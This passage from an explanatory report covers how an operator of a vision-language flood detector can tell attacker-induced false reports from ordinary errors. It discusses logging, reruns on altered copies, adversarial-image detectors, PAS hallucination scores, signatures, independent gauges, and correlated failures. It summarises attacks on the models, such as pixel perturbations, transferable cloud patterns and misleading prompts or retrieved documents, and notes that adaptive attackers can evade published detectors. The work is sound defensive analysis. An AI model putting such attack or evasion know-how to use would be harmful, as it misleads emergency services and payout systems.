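None of these differences is reliable on its own. A mountain's shadow can produce the same false lake every morning, so repetition doesn't prove an attack. The timing of the repeats helps, because false reports caused by a shadow depend on the sun's position, while induced ones might coincide with the dates on which bets or insurance contracts pay out. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that people twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris in April.

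The fact that someone profited from a false report also doesn't prove that the report was induced. Some prediction markets take bets on wildfires and other extreme weather, as Paddison (2026) describes in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, so a false report of a fire could make money for someone who had nothing to do with it. The more people bet, the more innocent winners there are, and Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on the Paris contracts in question was more than double the usual volume. An unusually large bet is better evidence than a profit because the trader placed it before anyone knew the result, but it could still come from someone with a good forecast.

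### Why one false report seldom settles it

Suppose the model reports a flood in the dry river town, and a phone call to the town hall shows that the report is false. Let a be the chance that someone attacked the system over this town on this day, s the chance that such an attack works, and f the false positive rate. Then

chance that someone induced the report = as / (as + (1 − a)f)

With s at 50% and f at 2%, the chance that a false report was induced depends mostly on a, so it can vary widely for the same report depending on what the operator knows about the circumstances. The chance is about 2% if one town in 1,000 is a target on a given day, and about 20% if one in 100 is. If the operator learns that a stranger bet heavily on a flood in that town and therefore raises a to 20%, the chance is about 86%.

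This is why a single false report seldom settles the matter, unless the operator has the files that led to it.

### What a log has to keep

To find out what caused a false report, the operator must be able to rerun the model under the same conditions. The log therefore has to include the original image as the sensor recorded it and the version that reached the model after tiling and resizing. It also has to include the whole prompt, with any earlier conversation, and the model version, including how its weights were quantized. If the system retrieved documents, the log needs full copies with their sources and retrieval times, because a web page can change or disappear within a day.

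The operator can then change one input at a time. If the reported flood disappears when the original image replaces the one the model received, something changed the file before it reached the model. If it disappears with a neutral question, the original wording caused the report, and if it disappears without the retrieved documents, the documents caused it. If the report survives all of these changes, the model probably misread an unaltered picture, or someone interfered with the scene or the sensor. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the operator should run each version several times and log the settings that control the randomness.

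Such a log isn't very large if it keeps full images only for alarms. At 135 megabytes each, the images behind 209 alarms total about 28 gigabytes, compared with 1.35 terabytes for all 10,000 scenes. For the other scenes, the satellite could keep a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. A common type is 32 bytes long, or about 320 kilobytes for 10,000 scenes. An investigator can later use the hash to detect that a file is not the one the camera produced, but can't recover the original from it. The satellite should send the hashes to the ground promptly, since someone who can alter pictures on board can probably alter the log too.

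A log can't show intentions or anything that happened before it began. A temperature record from the Paris airport, for example, would show the spike but not whether a hair dryer caused it. According to Insurance Journal, Météo-France's technicians examined the sensor data and also inspected the station, and the agency then filed its complaint.

### Running the model again on altered copies

Attacks that use small pixel changes often depend on fine detail, so cropping or blurring the picture may bring back the true description. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, built a defence on this idea. The software makes ten copies of the picture, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and checks whether

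(1/10) Σₖ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))) ≥ τ

Here x is the picture, Tₖ(x) is the k-th copy, z gives the embedding and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The threshold τ is set so that about 95% of clean pictures pass. If a picture fails, the VLM describes it and all ten copies, and the software compares the descriptions. If the descriptions differ too much, a language model that never receives the picture merges them, keeping what most of them share.

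In tests with three small VLMs and everyday photographs, this method caught between 91% and 99.9% of the attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the clean ones. It is also fast enough to be practical. On a workstation, a picture that passed the first check took 1.9 seconds instead of 1.8, but one that went through every stage took 22.9 seconds.

How well the defence works depends heavily on which copies it uses. M-Attack uses random crops to prepare its changes, and a version of the defence that used only crops did not help against it. The descriptions scored 0.359 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 0.360 with no defence and 0.722 for clean pictures. The mixture of copies raised the score to 0.673. But every copy in the mixture keeps the broad shapes in a picture, including the kind of cloud pattern used in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*. Those patterns worked about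 as well after compression, blur and resizing as before.

Ordinary errors can also survive this test. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy picture of two motorcycles in which the model reported three for most of the copies, so the merged description also had three. A shadow that looks like water would probably look like water in every crop. A flood report that survives the test may therefore be true, or it may come from an ordinary error, a broad pattern or a forged picture. A report that disappears suggests a pixel attack, but the model may also have been close to giving a different answer anyway.

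None of the 10,000 scenes were attacked, but running this test on all of them would flag 400 to 700 as attacked. Running it only on the 209 alarms would flag roughly 8 to 15, if it flags alarms at the same rate as other clean pictures. The alarms may well be less stable, because many of them are pictures the model has already misread.

### Detectors that ask irrelevant questions

Other detectors look for traces of an attack inside the model. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) asks the VLM a question unrelated to the picture, such as "Is there a clock?" It ignores the answer and records how the model spreads its attention over the visual tokens as it begins to reply. A simple classifier, trained on 5,000 clean pictures and their attacked versions, then uses this pattern to decide whether the picture was attacked.

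This detector caught at least 93% of the attacked pictures in the main tests at ε = 8/255, but only about 40% at 2/255. False alarms are the larger problem. In one test with 1,000 clean pictures and 100 attacked ones, the detector flagged all 100 attacked pictures but also 100 clean ones, so half its alarms were false. The researchers attribute the false alarms to testing with a different attack than the one used in training, which is puzzling because the falsely flagged pictures had not been attacked. Requiring alarms on two of three irrelevant questions left about 12 false alarms per 1,000 clean pictures. If one scene in 10,000 were attacked, that would still mean about 120 false alarms for each real one.

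Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each picture with many general phrases and summarise the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers. Their detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attacked picture higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 91% to 99.95% when it was trained on the same attack it faced. Random guessing would give 50%. When the attacker took the detector into account, the average AUC fell to 79% on one collection of pictures and 84% on another. The tests used small everyday pictures and CLIP-type models that pick a category, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work for a VLM describing a large satellite image. The drop still suggests that publishing a detector's details could help attackers evade it.

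### A second model or a neutral question

Asking a second model helps catch ordinary errors more than attacks. Two models with different training may not mistake the same field for water, but GHOST's pictures often fooled models they were not made for. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, the same altered pictures led all six VLMs, two of them built for remote sensing, to change their answers about weather. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because at least one model must be wrong and the operator has a reason to look at the picture.

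Asking a neutral question tests whether the wording of the original question caused the false report. If the model answers "one metre" when asked how deep the flood is, but "no" when asked in a new conversation whether there is a flood, the wording probably caused the error. The log then shows where the wording came from, though not why someone chose it. The test doesn't help if the cause is in the picture, because the model will answer "yes" to the neutral question too.

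### How far the answer rests on the image

A VLM's own earlier words can lead it to mention objects that aren't in the picture. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida developed the Prelim Attention Score (PAS) to detect this.

When a VLM writes a word, it divides its attention between the image, the instructions, a marker at the start of the input, and the words it has already written. The four shares add up to 1. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call the words already written the "prelim", and measure the share that goes to them:

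PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

Here k is the position of the word that names an object, j runs over the earlier words of the answer, and Aₕ(k, j) is the attention weight from word k to word j in attention head h. H is the number of heads in the model's first layer, which usually gave the best results. A high score means the model relied heavily on its own text, so the object is more likely to be a hallucination.

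The researchers also tried a more direct measure. They kept the words the model had written so far, swapped in other pictures, and compared its predictions for the next word with those for the real picture. If the predictions hardly change, the picture isn't contributing much. This method takes an extra run for every picture swapped in, and its best version had an average AUC of 82.2%, compared with 85.0% for PAS. PAS needs no extra training or runs, but it does need access to the model's attention, which an operator has with an open model such as Gemma 3 but usually not with a commercial one.

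The 85.0% is an average over three VLMs and two collections of everyday photographs. The best earlier method, which measures attention to the image instead, averaged 80.3%, though it beat PAS with one model on one collection. An 85% chance of ranking an invented object above a real one is useful for deciding what to check first, but it is too low for accepting or rejecting a flood report automatically.

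Despite the score's name, it is also unclear whether reliance on earlier words explains the result. In the first layer, the share of attention that goes to the written instructions predicted hallucinations almost as well (84.7% against 84.8% on one of the collections). Some of the score's success may also come from measuring how late a word appears, because later words have more earlier words to attend to and descriptions tend to drift away from the picture as they go on.

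A more basic problem for a flood detector is that the score is always zero for the first word of an answer, because no words come before it. If the operator asks "Is there a flood?" and the answer begins with a wrong "Yes", the score is still zero. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only long descriptions and objects that were present or absent, and they leave question answering to future work. In the laboratory's June 2026 announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) lists remote sensing among the uses that PAS "could eventually support".

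PAS would probably miss most of the attacks in this report. A pixel attack changes the visual tokens, so the model can attend closely to the image and still write "flood", and the same is true of a forged picture. A false statement in the prompt should draw attention to the instructions, which the score doesn't count. *Mirage in the Eyes* might be an exception, because its attack makes the model rely on a token in its own description. A high score on a false report is therefore weak evidence of an ordinary error, while a low score could equally come from a misread shadow or an attack.

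In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) compare the model's internal numbers with and without the image, and train a classifier to find words that don't depend on the image. This method should also miss induced reports, since an altered image does affect the answer.

### Where the picture came from

A provenance check establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The satellite or its operator can compute a hash of the image and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file matches the signed image. This catches faint pixel changes, added clouds and forged pictures without any judgement about what the picture shows.

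If the signature doesn't match, the operator should get the original and compare the two files. A difference alone proves little, because compression and colour correction also change nearly every pixel. The evidence that the report was induced is much stronger if the model reports a flood in the altered file but not in the original, and still reports none after the original goes through ordinary processing.

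Signatures only help detect changes made after signing. They would not reveal a printed pattern on a roof, a warmed sensor or a field that someone irrigated to look like a flood. If Météo-France had signed the temperature reading from Charles de Gaulle, the signature would have been valid because the number came from the official instrument. A valid signature also does not verify the prompt or the retrieved documents.

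A missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is forged. Genuine pictures lose their signatures when people screenshot or resize them, and a resident's photo of a real flood may never have had one. A service that rejected every unsigned picture would be hard to fool with forgeries, but it would also lose much of the information the public can provide during a disaster.

### Radar, river gauges and earlier passes

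The most useful checks compare the reported flood with other data. A river gauge records the water level, radar can find water through cloud, and an image from an earlier pass shows whether the water is always there. Altering one picture changes none of these. In Paris, readings from neighbouring stations made the spike look suspicious before anyone had explained it.

River gauges, radar and earlier images can help check a reported flood, but each has gaps. A gauge measures one point on one river, and many small streams have none. The next radar pass may come after the water has drained away, and flat dry ground can look like water to radar. Comparison with an earlier image can rule out a permanent lake but not a forged flood, because the earlier image would differ from a forged flood as well as a real one.

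Flood forecasters already combine weather models, radar estimates of rainfall, satellite products, gauges and their own expertise, according to SOPAC, a data centre at the University of California, San Diego. SOPAC adds measurements from ground stations that receive signals from navigation satellites such as GPS. Water vapour delays these signals, so a station can estimate the moisture above it every five minutes.

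NASA (2026) describes software called TACLS that looks for signs of severe weather in these measurements. Its developers combined three decades of station data from Southern California with records of heavy rain, atmospheric rivers and flash flood warnings. The software flags suspicious patterns, and a forecaster decides whether to issue a warning. In a simulation, it showed where flash floods would occur in California during the heavy rain of Christmas week 2025.

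Altering a satellite picture doesn't affect these stations, so they would be a good independent source. However, they measure moisture in the air, not water in the streets. Dry air over the river town would make a report of a flash flood doubtful, but it would not rule out a burst dam or a flood from rain that fell far upstream.

None of these instruments shows why a report was false. A normal gauge reading is consistent with either a misread shadow or an altered file, so the operator still needs the log. Instruments can also be tampered with. NPR reports that Polymarket has switched to a sensor at Paris–Le Bourget Airport, but a bet that depends on one sensor has much the same weakness at any location. Requiring the sensors at the two airports to agree would force a cheat to tamper with both.

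### When two checks fail together

A second independent check is very effective against ordinary errors. The model in the example leaves the operator with 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4% of the alarms are real. Adding a check that detects 90% of real floods and has a false positive rate of 1% would leave about 8 real alarms and 2 false ones, so about 80% would be real.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a flood is real by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate:

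(10 / 9,990) × (0.90 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as 80%. A third check as good as the second would multiply them by 90 again.

The multiplication is only valid if the second check is no more likely to be wrong when the first one is. In general,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

The last factor may be about 1% for chance errors checked against a river gauge, since a shadow on a hillside doesn't raise the water level. It will be higher for two models that look at the same hillside. If both models read the same forged picture, it could be around 90%, the same as their detection rate for real floods.

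Suppose someone adds five forged pictures of flooded towns to the set of scenes. If both checks are models that read the picture, about 4 of the 5 forgeries will pass both. The operator then has 8 real alarms, 2 chance errors and 4 forgeries, so only about 57% of the alarms are real, but the operator still believes 80% are. If the second check is a gauge, the expected number of forgeries that pass both is 5 × 0.90 × 0.01, or about 0.05.

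A second check needs a different source of information, not just a different model. Two checks that trace back to the same file should count as one. Shared sources can be hard to notice. Two models may use the same retrieved article, and a human analyst who reads the model's description before looking at the picture is no longer fully independent.

### Whether the cause matters to an emergency service

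An emergency service could reasonably say that this distinction matters little when a report comes in. The duty officer has to find out whether the town is under water, and would check the same way whether a shadow or an attacker caused the report. Looking for a culprit would take time away from checking the river. With about 200 ordinary false alarms per 10,000 scenes, treating each one as a possible crime would also quickly exhaust the staff.

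Only an attacker can choose when a false report happens and repeat it. An operator can measure the rate of chance errors and plan for it. If the satellite photographs 1,000 scenes a day, two independent checks let through about one false alarm every five days. Three false alarms on the same day should happen by chance less than once in two years, but an attacker could cause three on the night of a real storm. After a few nights like that, staff may start to ignore the alarms, including one for a real flood. Three at once could also be ordinary errors if the same storm confused both checks, so a cluster is a reason to review the log but doesn't prove an attack.

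In the first hour, the duty officer can treat every alarm alike, provided that the check uses a source the attacker is unlikely to control. Someone still has to go through the log afterwards to separate induced reports from ordinary errors, because the remedies are different. More training pictures of shadows might fix a model that mistakes them for water, but they wouldn't stop a person with access to the image files. That person may try again, especially if a $119 bet can earn more than $21,000.

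The cause of a false report matters most where nobody checks the report first. If an insurance contract or a bet pays out automatically on a reported flood, no duty officer phones the town hall to confirm it, and the money may be gone before anyone reads the log.
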